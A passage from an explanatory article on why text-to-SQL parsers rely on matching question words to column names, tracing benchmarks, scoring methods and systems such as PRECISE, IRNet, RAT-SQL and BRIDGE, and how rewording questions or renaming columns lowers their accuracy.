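# Why systems that turn questions into code depend on matching words, and how they fail when wording or column names change

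## Questions, databases and queries: what the systems do and how they are scored

A relational database stores data in tables of rows and columns, and SQL is the standard language for querying it. Many people who need answers from a database do not know SQL. Text-to-SQL systems let them ask questions in plain language. The system translates each question into an SQL query, and the database runs the query and returns the result. Engineers have built such systems since the 1970s, and most current ones use large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it.

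Through much of that history, a system that answered a question correctly could fail when someone reworded the question or renamed a column in the database, even though the meaning stayed the same. How much of this weakness remains is less clear. *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists resilience to varied wording among the main reasons for using language models. But *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that large models still lose accuracy on reworded questions.

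In an invented example, a ferry company keeps a table, `ferries`, that records each ship's capacity, the port where it is based and the port where it last called.

| name | capacity | home_port | last_port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isla | 450 | Oban | Mallaig |
| Corran | 120 | Mallaig | Oban |
| Mira | 300 | Oban | Oban |

Someone asks, "Which ferries have Oban as their home port?" The correct query is short, and it returns Isla and Mira:

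```
SELECT name FROM ferries WHERE home_port = 'Oban'
```

The same question can be asked with a synonym for "home port", as in "Which ferries have Oban as their base?" Anyone at the company would give the same answer. But a system that relied on shared words has no way to choose between the two port columns, because the words "home port" are gone and Oban appears in both.

An administrator might instead rename the column `home_port` to `base`, leaving the question and the data unchanged. The only column with "port" in its name is now `last_port`, so a system that relies on matching words will use that column in its query. The query runs without an error and returns Corran and Mira, with no warning to the user that it used the wrong column.

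Real systems fail this way. *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) renamed a column in a tennis database from `winner_name` to `champ_name`. Picard, then the best-scoring system on a leading benchmark, had correctly handled a question about the three youngest winners before the change, but wrote a wrong query after it.

### The basic terms

The *schema* of a database is its tables and columns, with their names, types and links. An *identifier* is the name of a table, column, function or variable, such as `ferries` or `home_port`. A *semantic parser* is a system that turns a sentence into a formal expression a computer can run. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) counts both SQL queries and Python code among the possible outputs, so text-to-SQL is one kind of semantic parsing. Like text-to-SQL systems, systems that turn requests into charts or ordinary programs must connect a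 user's words with names that somebody else chose.

Dave and colleagues write the task as a search for the most probable query Q, given a question q and a schema S:

Q̂ = arg max Pr(Q | q, S)

The system takes both the question and the schema as input. Renaming a column, which the user doesn't see, therefore changes that input just as rewording the question does.

*Schema linking* means deciding which tables and columns the words of a question refer to. Parsers have long done much of this by comparing words. This is easy when *lexical overlap*, the degree to which a question repeats the words in the schema's identifiers, is high, as in the ferry question, where "home port" matches `home_port`. In working databases the overlap is often low. *KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021) gives the example of a table on American school finance in which "federal revenue" refers to a column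 named `t_fed_rev`. That abbreviation can still be partly matched, but a neighbouring column, for money under the No Child Left Behind Act, is named `c14`, which no sensible question would contain.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions and databases on which researchers compare systems. Each question comes with a *gold query*, the query that the benchmark's annotators recorded as correct. Four benchmarks matter most here.

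WikiSQL, which Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) released with *Seq2SQL*, has 80,654 questions, each about a single table, drawn from 24,241 Wikipedia tables. Crowdworkers wrote the questions by rewording stilted ones that a program had generated from random queries.

Spider, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, has 10,181 questions over 200 databases with several tables each. The databases come from college courses, tutorials, Wikipedia and similar sources. Eleven computer science students wrote and reviewed the questions while being able to see the schema, which helps explain why so many Spider questions repeat column names.

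*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, which has 12,751 questions over 95 databases. The databases hold 33.4 gigabytes of data from 37 professional fields. Eleven native English speakers with some knowledge of databases wrote the questions, and a separate team of data engineers and database students wrote the SQL.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 632 tasks from business data work, on databases that often contain more than 1,000 columns. Eight of its authors collected SQL from tutorials, forums and real projects, rewrote it, and then wrote questions that the rewritten SQL would answer.

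### Four kinds of change

A *perturbation* is a controlled change to a question or a database, made to test whether the system still answers correctly.

| Change | In the ferry example | Must the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced word | "home port" becomes "base" | Yes, if the new word means the same in this database |
| Rephrased sentence | "Name every ship that Oban is home to" | Only if the whole request survives |
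| Renamed or reorganised schema | `home_port` becomes `base` | Yes, but the gold query has to change |
| Surface noise | "wich ferries have oban as there home port" | Yes, if the intended words are still plain |

Surface noise (typing errors, odd capitals, stray spaces) is the simplest case. It does not change the meaning of the request unless an error turns one port's name into another's.

Replacing a word requires more care, because whether two words are synonyms depends on the database. With the table above, "the biggest ferry" can only mean the one with the largest capacity. If the table also had a column for length, the phrase could mean the longest ferry instead.

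Rephrasing a whole sentence is even riskier. Chang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to paraphrase 100 Spider questions, five times each, giving them a short description of each database but not its schema. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the meaning. Even one paraphrase that they print as sound changes "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" to "Show the number of airlines that have at least ten flights", which asks for a count instead of a list. A system that answered the new question literally would be marked wrong. So a fall in accuracy on paraphrases can reflect both the system's fragility and the paraphrasers' mistakes, and only checking the paraphrases can separate the two.

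Renaming a column does not change the data, so the result must stay the same. But the old gold query names a column that no longer exists, so it has to be rewritten, which Chang and colleagues did with a program. They also reorganised schemas, such as by splitting `fullname` into `firstname` and `lastname`, or by replacing a text column for sex with a true-or-false column `is_male`. These changes preserve the facts, though the result may have a different layout. More loosely, they treat a person's age and birth year as interchangeable, which holds only for a fixed date.

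All these tests measure whether a system stays consistent, and a system could pass them by paying too little attention to the wording. Chang and colleagues therefore added changes that *should* alter the query, such as asking for the eight youngest winners instead of the three youngest. Picard failed on that example too, because it treated the 8 as an age.

### Two ways to mark an answer

*Exact-match accuracy* is the share of predicted queries whose clauses match those of the gold query. In Yu and colleagues' version for Spider, a script splits both queries into clauses (what to select, which rows to keep, how to group and sort) and compares each clause as an unordered set. Queries that list the same conditions in a different order still match, though a plain string comparison would reject them. The script also ignores values, so a query for ferries based in Mallaig would count as a match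 for the Oban question.

*Execution accuracy* is the share of predicted queries that return the same result as the gold query. For N questions,

EX = (number of questions for which the two results are identical) / N

The definition of "identical" varies a little. Li and colleagues compare results as sets, ignoring row order and repeated rows, because their annotators could not agree on when a question calls for removing duplicates. A wrongly sorted list can therefore pass, but they estimate that under 1 percent of BIRD's questions require a particular order.

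The two scores can disagree in either direction. Suppose the question is "What is the largest capacity of any ferry?" and the gold query is the first of these, while the system produces the second:

```
SELECT MAX(capacity) FROM ferries
SELECT capacity FROM ferries ORDER BY capacity DESC LIMIT 1
```

Both return 450. Execution accuracy accepts the prediction and exact match rejects it, since the clauses differ. Now go back to the ferries based in Oban, and suppose the system writes this:

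```
SELECT name FROM ferries WHERE capacity > 200
```

The query does not check ports. It still returns Isla and Mira, because the two Oban ships happen to be the large ones, so it counts as correct under execution accuracy. If the company bought a 500-passenger ferry for Mallaig, the query would return that ship too, and the result would be wrong.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, built a stricter test to measure how often standard scoring misjudges a query. For each gold query they generated near misses that differed in one detail, such as another column or "more than" in place of "at least". They filled 1,000 random databases for each schema and kept a small set that distinguished the gold query from its near misses, 42 per query on average. A prediction had to return the same result as the gold query on all of them to count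 as correct. They then rescored 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard. Exact match, after they fixed a bug in the official script, had a false negative rate of 2.6 percent on average and 8.1 percent for the worst-affected system. Running the queries only on Spider's original databases accepted wrong queries at an average rate of 6.5 percent, and 11 percent among the hardest questions.

These scoring errors are small compared with many of the drops that perturbation studies report, but they are not evenly distributed. A reworded question can lead a system to write a different query that is just as good, which exact match would count as a failure. Execution accuracy is usually the better measure of whether a system still works after a question is reworded.

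Both scores assume that the gold query is correct, but often it isn't. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8 percent of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. They also found errors in 62.8 percent of the 121 examples with public gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 whose tasks require only SQL. Their definition of an error includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, but some cases are clear mistakes. For example, one BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its gold query uses a column that also counts kindergarten.

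A perturbation study is probably less affected by such errors than a leaderboard, because it compares a system with itself on the same questions. The errors can still matter, because rewording a question that was already ambiguous may make its other reading more likely.

### Points and percentages

A fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 percent is a drop of 20 percentage points, or 25 percent in relative terms, since 20 is a quarter of 80. Papers report both kinds of figure, sometimes without saying which, and the relative one is always larger. When Chang and colleagues altered databases, Picard's average accuracy fell from 78.9 to 55.0 percent, a loss of about 24 points that they describe as a drop of 30 percent. Dave and colleagues give the loss of the language model LLaMA-70B on one set of paraphrases as around 10 percentage points. Comparing the 30 directly with the 10 makes the gap look wider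 than it is. Relative figures also make gains look larger. After Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, the accuracy of a system named CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent, which is 19 points or 31 percent.

The choice between reporting absolute and relative drops matters most when the systems being compared start from different scores. A fall from 90 to 80 percent and a fall from 20 to 10 percent are both 10 points, but the relative drops are 11 percent and 50 percent. Relative drops can therefore make a weak system look far more fragile than a strong one that lost the same number of questions.

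Chang and colleagues also measure *relative robustness accuracy*, the share of the examples a system answered correctly before a perturbation that it still answers correctly after it. Suppose a system gets 80 questions out of 100 right before a change and 60 right after it, and 5 of those 60 are questions it previously got wrong. Then it still answers 55 of the original 80 correctly, and its relative robustness accuracy is 69 percent. Dividing the second overall score by the first would give 75 percent.

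## Parsers built to match words, 1970s to 2020

Engineers built the first database interfaces by hand, one database at a time. A typical system used a *semantic grammar*, a set of rules that combined ordinary grammar with the vocabulary of a single subject. For the ferry company, the rules might record that "home port", "base" and "based in" all refer to `home_port`. One early subject was lunar geology; *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2019) lists a 1973 paper on it by William Woods.

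These word lists could cover any synonym their writer thought of, but Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, put the work at months of a programmer's time for each database. Even Microsoft English Query, a later commercial product, took an undergraduate more than 15 hours per database to set up for the paper's tests.

The lists also had to be long. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. A column name is one person's choice of word, so on these figures someone who has never seen the schema has less than a one in five chance of choosing the same one. Adding aliases raised success rates three- to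 fivefold, but even 20 synonyms for a single command raised the chance of a match only to about 80 percent.

A database question gives a parser more clues than a one-word command because it contains several words, and a value such as "Oban" can point to a column whose name isn't in the question. But a computer that doesn't recognise a command usually reports an error, whereas a parser that picks the wrong column returns a wrong answer.

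### PRECISE: an answer or a refusal

Popescu and colleagues wanted to eliminate both the manual work and the wrong answers. Their system, PRECISE, builds its own lexicon from the names of the tables and columns and the values stored in them. It splits these into words, reduces each word to its stem, and adds synonyms from WordNet, a general-purpose database of English word meanings. A column called Required Experience therefore also matches "need experience".

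PRECISE requires every word in a question, apart from function words such as "the", to belong to exactly one lexicon entry, and every entry to stand for a different table, column or value. A word that names a column must pair with a value of that column, and the two must be grammatically connected in the sentence. The question must also contain a question word, such as "what" or "which". Popescu and colleagues call a question that meets these conditions *semantically tractable*.

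One example question for PRECISE is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", asked about a table of jobs with columns for description, company and platform. The lexicon lists "system" as a synonym of "platform". "HP" is ambiguous because it occurs in the data both as a company and as a platform. But PRECISE may use each column only once, and "Unix" can only be a platform, so "HP" has to be the company.

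They proved that, for any tractable question, PRECISE returns exactly the interpretations that its lexicon and grammatical analysis allow. If two interpretations lead to different queries, it asks the user to choose. If there are none, it asks the user to reword the question. They tested it on several hundred questions for each of three databases, and it accepted 97 percent of the questions about restaurants, 88 percent of those about jobs and 77.5 percent of those about geography. Every query it produced agreed with the one an expert had written. It rejected "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?", for example, because "neighborhood" was not in its lexicon.

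The guarantee holds only relative to the lexicon. If WordNet supplied a synonym that was wrong for a particular database, PRECISE could return a wrong query and still satisfy the theorem. That didn't happen on these three databases, which were small and covered familiar subjects.

PRECISE depended on matching words at least as heavily as the parsers that followed it, but it did not guess when a word had no match. If a user asked which ferries have Oban "as their base" and PRECISE had no entry for "base", it would ask the user to reword the question, while a less cautious parser might guess `last_port`. Popescu and colleagues thought this strictness essential because one unknown word can change the meaning of a question.

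### IRNet: labels on the question

WikiSQL and Spider changed the goal to building a single parser that could learn from many databases and then query a new one. None of the databases in Spider's test set appear in its training data. The leading parsers were neural networks, which represent words as vectors (lists of numbers) and learn from examples how to combine them. They replaced hand-written grammars, but most kept a step that compared strings.

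*Towards Complex Text-to-SQL in Cross-Domain Database with Intermediate Representation* (Guo, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRNet, which matches words in the question to column and table names before its network runs. IRNet checks every sequence of one to six words in the question, starting with the longest. If a sequence equals a column name or forms part of one, IRNet labels it as a column. It labels tables the same way, but uses the column label when both fit. Once it has labelled a sequence, it discards any others that overlap with it.

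In the ferry question, "home port" matches `home_port`. IRNet then drops "port" as a separate word, so `last_port` gets no label. It also marks the matched column as an exact or partial match.

IRNet handles values more indirectly, because Guo and colleagues assumed that the parser could not read the data. It treats text in single quotation marks as a value and looks it up in ConceptNet, a large public network of everyday concepts. ConceptNet may list the value as a type of another concept, or as related to one. If that concept matches a column name, IRNet labels the column too.

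The network turns these labels into vectors and combines them with the vectors for the words and columns. So when it chooses a column, it has both a rough representation of what the name means and an explicit sign that the name appeared in the question.

### RAT-SQL: matches inside the attention mechanism

Wang, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *RAT-SQL*, put the matches inside the network. Their parser is a transformer, a network in which each item repeatedly updates its vector by mixing in information from the others. The items here are the words of the question and the columns and tables of the schema. A score determines how much attention item i pays to item j:

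e_ij = x_i W_Q (x_j W_K + r_ij)ᵀ / √d

Here x_i and x_j are the vectors of the two items, W_Q and W_K are matrices of learned weights, and d is a constant that keeps the scores in a workable range. An ordinary transformer has no r_ij. Wang and colleagues added it as a learned vector that stands for a known relation between the two items. Multiplying out the bracket separates its effect:

e_ij = x_i W_Q (x_j W_K)ᵀ / √d + x_i W_Q r_ijᵀ / √d

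The first term compares the contents of the two items. The second uses the relation between them, regardless of item j's vector, so an "exact match" relation can raise the score of a column whose name the network represents poorly.

To find these relations, RAT-SQL first reduces words to their dictionary forms, so that "cars" becomes "car". It then compares every run of one to five question words with every column and table name, and records an exact match, a partial match or no match. It also searches the database and links a question word to any column that contains it as a value. Other relations describe the schema itself, such as two columns belonging to the same table.

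Wang and colleagues added the name matches because the network did not detect them on its own. In all their experiments, ordinary attention was insensitive to matching text, even when a question word and a column name started with identical vectors.

Their main example is a Spider question about a database of cars: "For the cars with 4 cylinders, which model has the largest horsepower?" The table below shows how their matching rules apply to this question and to the same question with "power" in place of "horsepower".

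| Question word | What it links to | Kind of link | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| cars | tables `cars_data`, `car_names` and `car_makers` | partial name match | stays |
| 4 | `cylinders`, and any other column containing a 4 | value | stays |
| cylinders | column `cylinders` | exact name match | stays |
| model | columns called `model` in `car_names` and `model_list` | exact name match | stays |
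| model | table `model_list` | partial name match | stays |
| horsepower | column `horsepower` | exact name match | vanishes |

Even in the original wording, word matches alone do not determine the query. "Model" matches two columns equally well, and "cars" matches a table that the query does not need. Wang and colleagues inspected how the trained parser aligned the original question with the schema and found that it matched "cylinders", "model" and "horsepower" to the right columns. It also passed over `car_makers`, using the evidence that the other two car tables contain those columns. The three words strongly affected the alignment of the words around them, so the whole phrase "largest horsepower" was aligned with `horsepower`.

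Replacing "horsepower" with "power" in the question removes only one link, but that link identified the column to sort by. No value link can replace it, since the question doesn't mention a specific horsepower. The parser still has word vectors from GloVe, a collection in which words used in similar contexts have similar vectors, so "power" and "horsepower" may well be close. "Cylinders" still points to the table `cars_data`, but doesn't distinguish between that table's columns. "Largest" suggests a column of numbers, which fits `weight` as well as `horsepower`. The parser may still write the correct query, but it has to rely on hints that several columns share.

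The ferry question is harder for RAT-SQL. When "base" replaces "home port", the parser has only the value link from "Oban", which points to both port columns.

### BRIDGE: values written next to their columns

Guo and colleagues examined 483 questions that IRNet got wrong and found that 32.3 percent mentioned a value without naming its column, so the value was the only clue to the column. *Bridging Textual and Tabular Data for Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2020) introduced BRIDGE, a parser designed to address this problem.

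BRIDGE writes the question and the whole schema as one line of text, with a marker before each table and column name. It compares the question with the list of values each column can take, allowing for small differences in spelling, and inserts up to two matching values after the column's name. One example is a question about houses and apartments. The relevant column is called `Property_Type_Code`, a name nobody would use in conversation, but its values include "House" and "Apartment". After these are inserted, the column's entry contains words from the question.

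BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, then reads the whole line. Lin and colleagues did not label exact or partial name matches for it, relying instead on its attention to connect words that occur in both the question and the schema. Matching was still central to the design, but BERT now matched names internally. Value matching had mixed results in later tests on altered databases.

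Unlike PRECISE, BRIDGE fell back on a default query when none of its candidate queries passed a check for valid SQL. The default query counted the rows of the first table.

### What the matches were worth

An *ablation* measures what a component contributes by removing it and testing the system again. Guo et al. and Wang et al. both ran ablations on string matching. Gan, Chen and Purver (2023), in *Re-appraising the Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, later repeated the test on RAT-SQL and on GNN, a parser that represents the schema as a graph. All figures below are exact-match accuracy percentages on Spider's development set.

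| Parser | Tested by | With name matching | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRNet | Guo and colleagues | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| IRNet with BERT | Guo and colleagues | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| RAT-SQL, no value links | Wang and colleagues | 55.1 | 40.4 |
| RAT-SQL | Gan and colleagues | 62.7 | 51.9 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | Gan and colleagues | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| GNN | Gan and colleagues | 47.6 | 24.9 |
| GNN with BERT | Gan and colleagues | 49.3 | 47.1 |

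Without BERT, the matches raised accuracy by between 8 and 23 points, a large gain for such a simple step. The two RAT-SQL results differ partly because Wang and colleagues had already removed the value links, which could otherwise make up for some of the missing name matches. In their tests, adding value links raised accuracy from 55.1 to 60.5 percent. The parser also relied on the relations that describe the schema's structure. Without them, accuracy was 35.6 percent.

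With BERT, removing the match labels barely lowers RAT-SQL's score. Gan and colleagues traced part of its original dependence on the labels to its use of separate networks to encode the question, the columns and the tables. The word "singer" in a question and the table name `singer` could therefore end up with unrelated vectors. The match labels made up for this. When the researchers rebuilt RAT-SQL with one shared network and no BERT, removing the labels lowered its score by 3.8 points instead of 10.8. IRNet still lost 6.4 points without the labels when it used BERT, so the effect depends on the parser.

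Parsers with BERT still depended on shared words. The ablation removes a label that marks two words as matching, but it leaves the words in the input, where BERT can find them. Testing the dependence requires changing the words, and these parsers lost accuracy on synonyms with or without the labels.

BRIDGE's ablations fit this reading. Removing the inserted values lowered its average accuracy on Spider from 68.2 to 66.6 percent, while removing BERT lowered it to 17.7. The values mattered more on the hardest questions, where accuracy fell from 51.8 to 42.8 percent without them. The overall loss was also larger on WikiSQL, at 3.6 points, probably because 76.8 percent of its gold queries contain a text value, against 31 percent in Spider. When Lin and colleagues inserted a bare marker in place of the value, accuracy stayed about as high, so most of the benefit seems to have come from flagging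 the right column.

None of these tests separates matching words from schema linking in general, because the only links they remove are ones that string comparison produced. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining the Role of Schema Linking in Text-to-SQL*, did separate the two. (This is a different team from the one behind Spider 2.0.) Three computer science students corrected a script's links between question words and schema items throughout Spider's training and development sets. The researchers then trained a simple parser with BERT in several versions:

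| Source of the links | Exact-match accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| No linking component | 57.4 |
| Parser learns to link from string-matched examples | 59.2 |
| Parser learns to link from human-corrected examples | 61.4 |
| Parser receives the human-corrected links themselves | 72.4 |

Learning from string matches added less than 2 points, while receiving the correct links added 15, so a parser gains far more from being told what a word refers to than from being told that it matches a name. The string matches missed cases such as "altitude" for a column named `elevation`. Lei and colleagues may overstate the case when they call schema linking the crux of the whole task. When Wang and colleagues forced RAT-SQL to use the correct columns and tables, its accuracy rose only from 62.7 to 69.8 percent. Forcing the correct query structure instead gave 73.0 percent, and forcing both gave 99.4.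 Most of the questions that RAT-SQL got wrong had both kinds of error.

### The case for matching words

Designers had a good reason to use string matching, because parsers had to handle databases with unfamiliar words. Guo and colleagues point out that 35 percent of the words in Spider's development schemas never occur in its training schemas. A network usually has poor vectors for words it has not learned from. Comparing strings requires no learning, so it works as well on an obscure technical term as on "name". If a user types a term that is also a column name, the match is strong evidence, and a parser that ignored it would perform worse.

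Matching also lets a parser reuse what it has learned about sentences. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Transfer-Learnable Natural Language Interface for Databases*, made this the basis of their design. Their system finds the words that refer to columns and values and tags them with symbols such as c₂ and v₂. A question about which film a certain director made with a certain actor, and a question about the population of a place in County Mayo, then lead to the same query pattern:

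```
SELECT c1 WHERE c2 = v2 AND c3 = v3
```

A network that has learned the pattern from data about films can apply it to data about counties. The system reached 82 percent execution accuracy on WikiSQL and could also answer questions from a second benchmark, OVERNIGHT, without retraining.

The alternative was to collect training questions for every new database, which *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, 2004) had already called prohibitively expensive. Comparing names took a few lines of code, which was far less work than months of programming or labelling thousands of questions.

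The designers also knew that people don't always use the schema's words. Wang, Tian and colleagues give the example of asking "how many people live in" to get a column called `population`. To handle such wording, they collected phrases for each column by hand, which brought back a small version of the old word lists. Guo and colleagues attributed 15.2 percent of IRNet's failures to columns that appeared in the question only in part or as a synonym, and suggested adding a comparison of word vectors.

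Matching was a sound choice as one source of evidence among several, but a trained network could give it too much weight. Lei and colleagues saw signs of this in their own parser, which tended to favour columns whose exact names occurred in the question. When asked for the average rank of the winners in all matches, it linked "rank" to a column called `rank` in another table, when the right column was `winner_rank`. The weight a network gives such matches depends on its training questions. If nearly all of them repeat the names of the columns they need, a parser can score well in training without learning much else.

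## Training questions that repeat column names, 2018 to 2021

Spider was meant to test whether a parser could write complex queries for unfamiliar databases, and its creators deliberately removed many other difficulties. Eight computer science students proficient in SQL wrote 20 to 50 questions for each database, along with the matching queries, using a web tool that showed them both the schema and the data. The queries for each database had to cover a long list of SQL features, so a student could start with a query that covered a missing feature and then write a question to match it.

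Yu and colleagues also set rules that encouraged explicit wording. Annotators could not ask for "the most popular class", because popularity might mean ratings or enrolment, or about employees who "report to John", because a parser would need to know that this refers to the column `manager_id`. Each question had to specify what to return. The team also expanded abbreviated column names, so that `stu_id` became "student id", which made a question more likely to contain a column's name by chance.

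These rules made sense in 2018, when the best parser reached only 12.4 percent exact-match accuracy on new databases even with vague questions excluded. But the easiest way to refer to a column unambiguously is to use its name.

de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, pointed out that the students did not actually want any information from the databases. Some of their questions are nearly literal translations of the SQL, such as one about customers "who bought product 'food' at least once". The same thing happens when annotators work from written prompts. In MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues, one prompt described a restaurant that "should serve chinese food and should be in the south". The annotator asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where an ordinary customer would just ask for a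 Chinese restaurant.

*Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) compares two ways to request information from a driving school's database. Someone who knows the schema might ask for the total lesson time of a customer with the first name Rylan and the last name Goodwin, which repeats three column names. Someone who has never seen the schema might ask, "How long did Rylan Goodwin's lesson last?", which repeats none of them. However, only the longer question makes clear that the times of several lessons should be added together.

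### How often questions name their columns

Lee and colleagues measured how often the questions in Spider, KaggleDBQA and eight older datasets name the columns used in their gold queries. Their main measure counts only questions that explicitly name every column the gold query uses to filter rows or groups. These make up 40.8 percent of the questions in Spider's training set, compared with 0 to 5.2 percent in the older datasets. For the columns that a query returns, the figure is 52.4 percent in Spider's training set and at most 32.9 percent in the older datasets.

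KaggleDBQA's annotators did not need to know SQL and saw plain descriptions in place of the column names. Separate experts wrote the queries. Only 8.7 percent of the questions name all their filter columns, but the instructions also asked annotators to avoid exact phrases from the column headings, so this figure does not show how often people would name columns without that instruction. The older datasets are better evidence that Spider is unusual, because different researchers collected them for different purposes.

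Even in Spider, fewer than half of the questions meet this definition, but the definition is strict because one unnamed column disqualifies a question. It also doesn't count values as clues. In 89 percent of Spider's training examples, the question mentions every value in the query, and a parser that can search the data can often use a value to find its column.

*Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing* (Suhr, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports a figure of 72.4 percent for Spider's development set, much higher than Lee and colleagues' 39.2 percent. The main difference is that Suhr and colleagues included questions whose queries don't compare any column with a value, and these pass automatically. They estimate that about 55 percent of Spider's questions don't require copying a value into the query. If all of those pass, along with 39.2 percent of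 the rest, the total is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.392, or about 73 percent. The lower figure is therefore the better measure of how often questions name their filter columns.

### Testing parsers on other datasets

Suhr and colleagues wanted to know how well a parser trained on Spider would handle questions that other people had written. They trained a BERT-based parser on Spider and WikiSQL, then tested it on the eight older datasets without further training. Earlier parsers for these datasets had trained on questions about the same database they were tested on. The new parser had access to each database's schema but not its data.

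They first removed some test questions, including those whose correct result was an empty table. On the full Restaurants dataset, a system that always returned an empty table would have scored 51.6 percent, more than the parser's 45.2 percent. The table below gives the parser's execution accuracy on the remaining questions next to Lee and colleagues' overlap figures, all as percentages.

| Dataset | Subject | Questions naming all filter columns | Questions naming all returned columns | Execution accuracy |
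|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (development set) | many | 39.2 | 48.2 | 69.0 |
| GeoQuery | US geography | 3.8 | 32.9 | 41.6 |
| IMDB | films | 1.6 | 7.1 | 24.6 |
| Yelp | businesses | 4.2 | 5.7 | 19.8 |
| Academic | publications | 5.2 | 15.1 | 8.2 |
| Restaurants | restaurants | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Advising | university courses | 4.0 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| ATIS | flights | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Scholar | research papers | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

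Accuracy was highest on the two datasets with the most overlap, but more overlap did not always mean higher accuracy. Questions in Academic name their columns more often than questions in IMDB do, yet the parser was only a third as accurate on Academic.

To find out what went wrong, Suhr and colleagues examined 20 wrong predictions from each of the eight datasets. A prediction could have more than one error:

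- In 40 percent, the parser compared a value with the wrong column. When asked to list "James Bond" directors, it searched for a director named James Bond.
- In 31 percent, it left out a condition, such as the title of the paper in question.
- In 29 percent, it misjudged where a value began or ended. It treated the course "FIN 340" as one value, although the database stores the department and the number separately.
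- In 27 percent, it returned a reasonable column that broke the dataset's conventions, such as a paper's title where the gold query returns its ID.
- In 20 percent, it returned a clearly wrong column. When asked how many people live in Austin, it counted rows instead of reading the `population` column.

The first and last kinds of error fit the idea that the parser had learned too little about what columns mean. But a parser that could match every synonym would still fail on the paper IDs, because nothing in the question or schema indicates that convention. The parser also wrote its queries in a simplified form of SQL that could express only 17.3 percent of the ATIS gold queries. Changes in wording therefore explain only part of the drop from 69 percent to almost zero on some datasets.

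KaggleDBQA has the same limitation, since its queries are also more complex than Spider's. RAT-SQL with BERT fell from 65.6 percent exact-match accuracy on Spider's test set to 13.6 percent on KaggleDBQA. To measure how much of this drop came from obscure column names, Lee and colleagues rewrote the names in plain words, so that `t_fed_rev` became "total federal revenue". Accuracy rose to 19.0 percent, recovering about a tenth of the loss. Plain names are easier both to understand and to match, so this test can't show which helped.

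RAT-SQL was also tested with descriptions of the columns. One question asks how many samples in a pesticide database "come from other countries". The parser chose the column `country` without the descriptions and `origin` with them. According to its description, `origin` records whether a sample was imported.

Spider has no column descriptions, so Lee and colleagues generated artificial ones that only repeated the column and table names. A parser trained on these and then on a few questions from the target database was no more accurate with real descriptions (17.6 percent) than without any (18.0 percent). When the researchers also trained it on the other KaggleDBQA databases, descriptions raised its accuracy from 22.8 to 26.8 percent. The parser apparently had to be trained on informative descriptions before it would use them.

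### Removing column names from Spider's questions

A cleaner test changes only the questions and keeps the databases and queries the same. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a test, Spider-Realistic, with 508 questions from Spider's development set. The questions were chosen because their queries compare a column with a value or use one in a clause such as ORDER BY, which sorts the results. The first author rewrote each question by hand to remove the names of these columns. For example, the stadium "with the highest capacity" became the one "that can accommodate the most people". The questions kept the names of columns that the query returns. The share of questions naming all their filter columns fell from 39.2 to 1.8 percent.

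Deng and colleagues tested RAT-SQL with BERT in two versions, one that could look up the question's words in the data and one that could not. The first two rows below give execution accuracy, and the others give F1, a score out of 100 that falls when parts of a clause are missing or extra.

| Measure | Could the parser search the data? | Spider | Spider-Realistic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
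| Whole query | yes | 72.3 | 62.1 | −10.2 |
| Whole query | no | 69.8 | 52.4 | −17.4 |
| Columns to return (SELECT) | no | 89.2 | 86.2 | −3.0 |
| Row filters (WHERE) | yes | 79.2 | 74.2 | −5.0 |
| Row filters (WHERE) | no | 71.7 | 55.6 | −16.1 |
| Sorting (ORDER BY) | yes | 81.3 | 61.9 | −19.4 |
| Sorting (ORDER BY) | no | 81.5 | 64.3 | −17.2 |

The whole-query rows make the effect of the rewording look larger than it was, because the 508 questions are harder than the full development set. The clause scores are more informative. Scores for SELECT clauses, whose column names stayed in the questions, barely fell. Scores for WHERE clauses fell sharply only when the parser could not search the data for values. Sorting rarely involves a value from the question, and its scores fell sharply in both versions of the parser. So the parser did worst where the rewording left it with neither a column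 name nor a value to match.

Deng and colleagues then tried to teach the parser how text relates to tables before it saw any SQL. They took BERT and trained it further on ToTTo, a dataset of about 120,000 Wikipedia tables, each paired with a sentence that describes part of it. The model saw the sentence and the column names, but not the table's contents. It had three tasks:

1. Decide which columns the sentence refers to.
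2. Decide which words in the sentence are values.
3. Match each value to its column.

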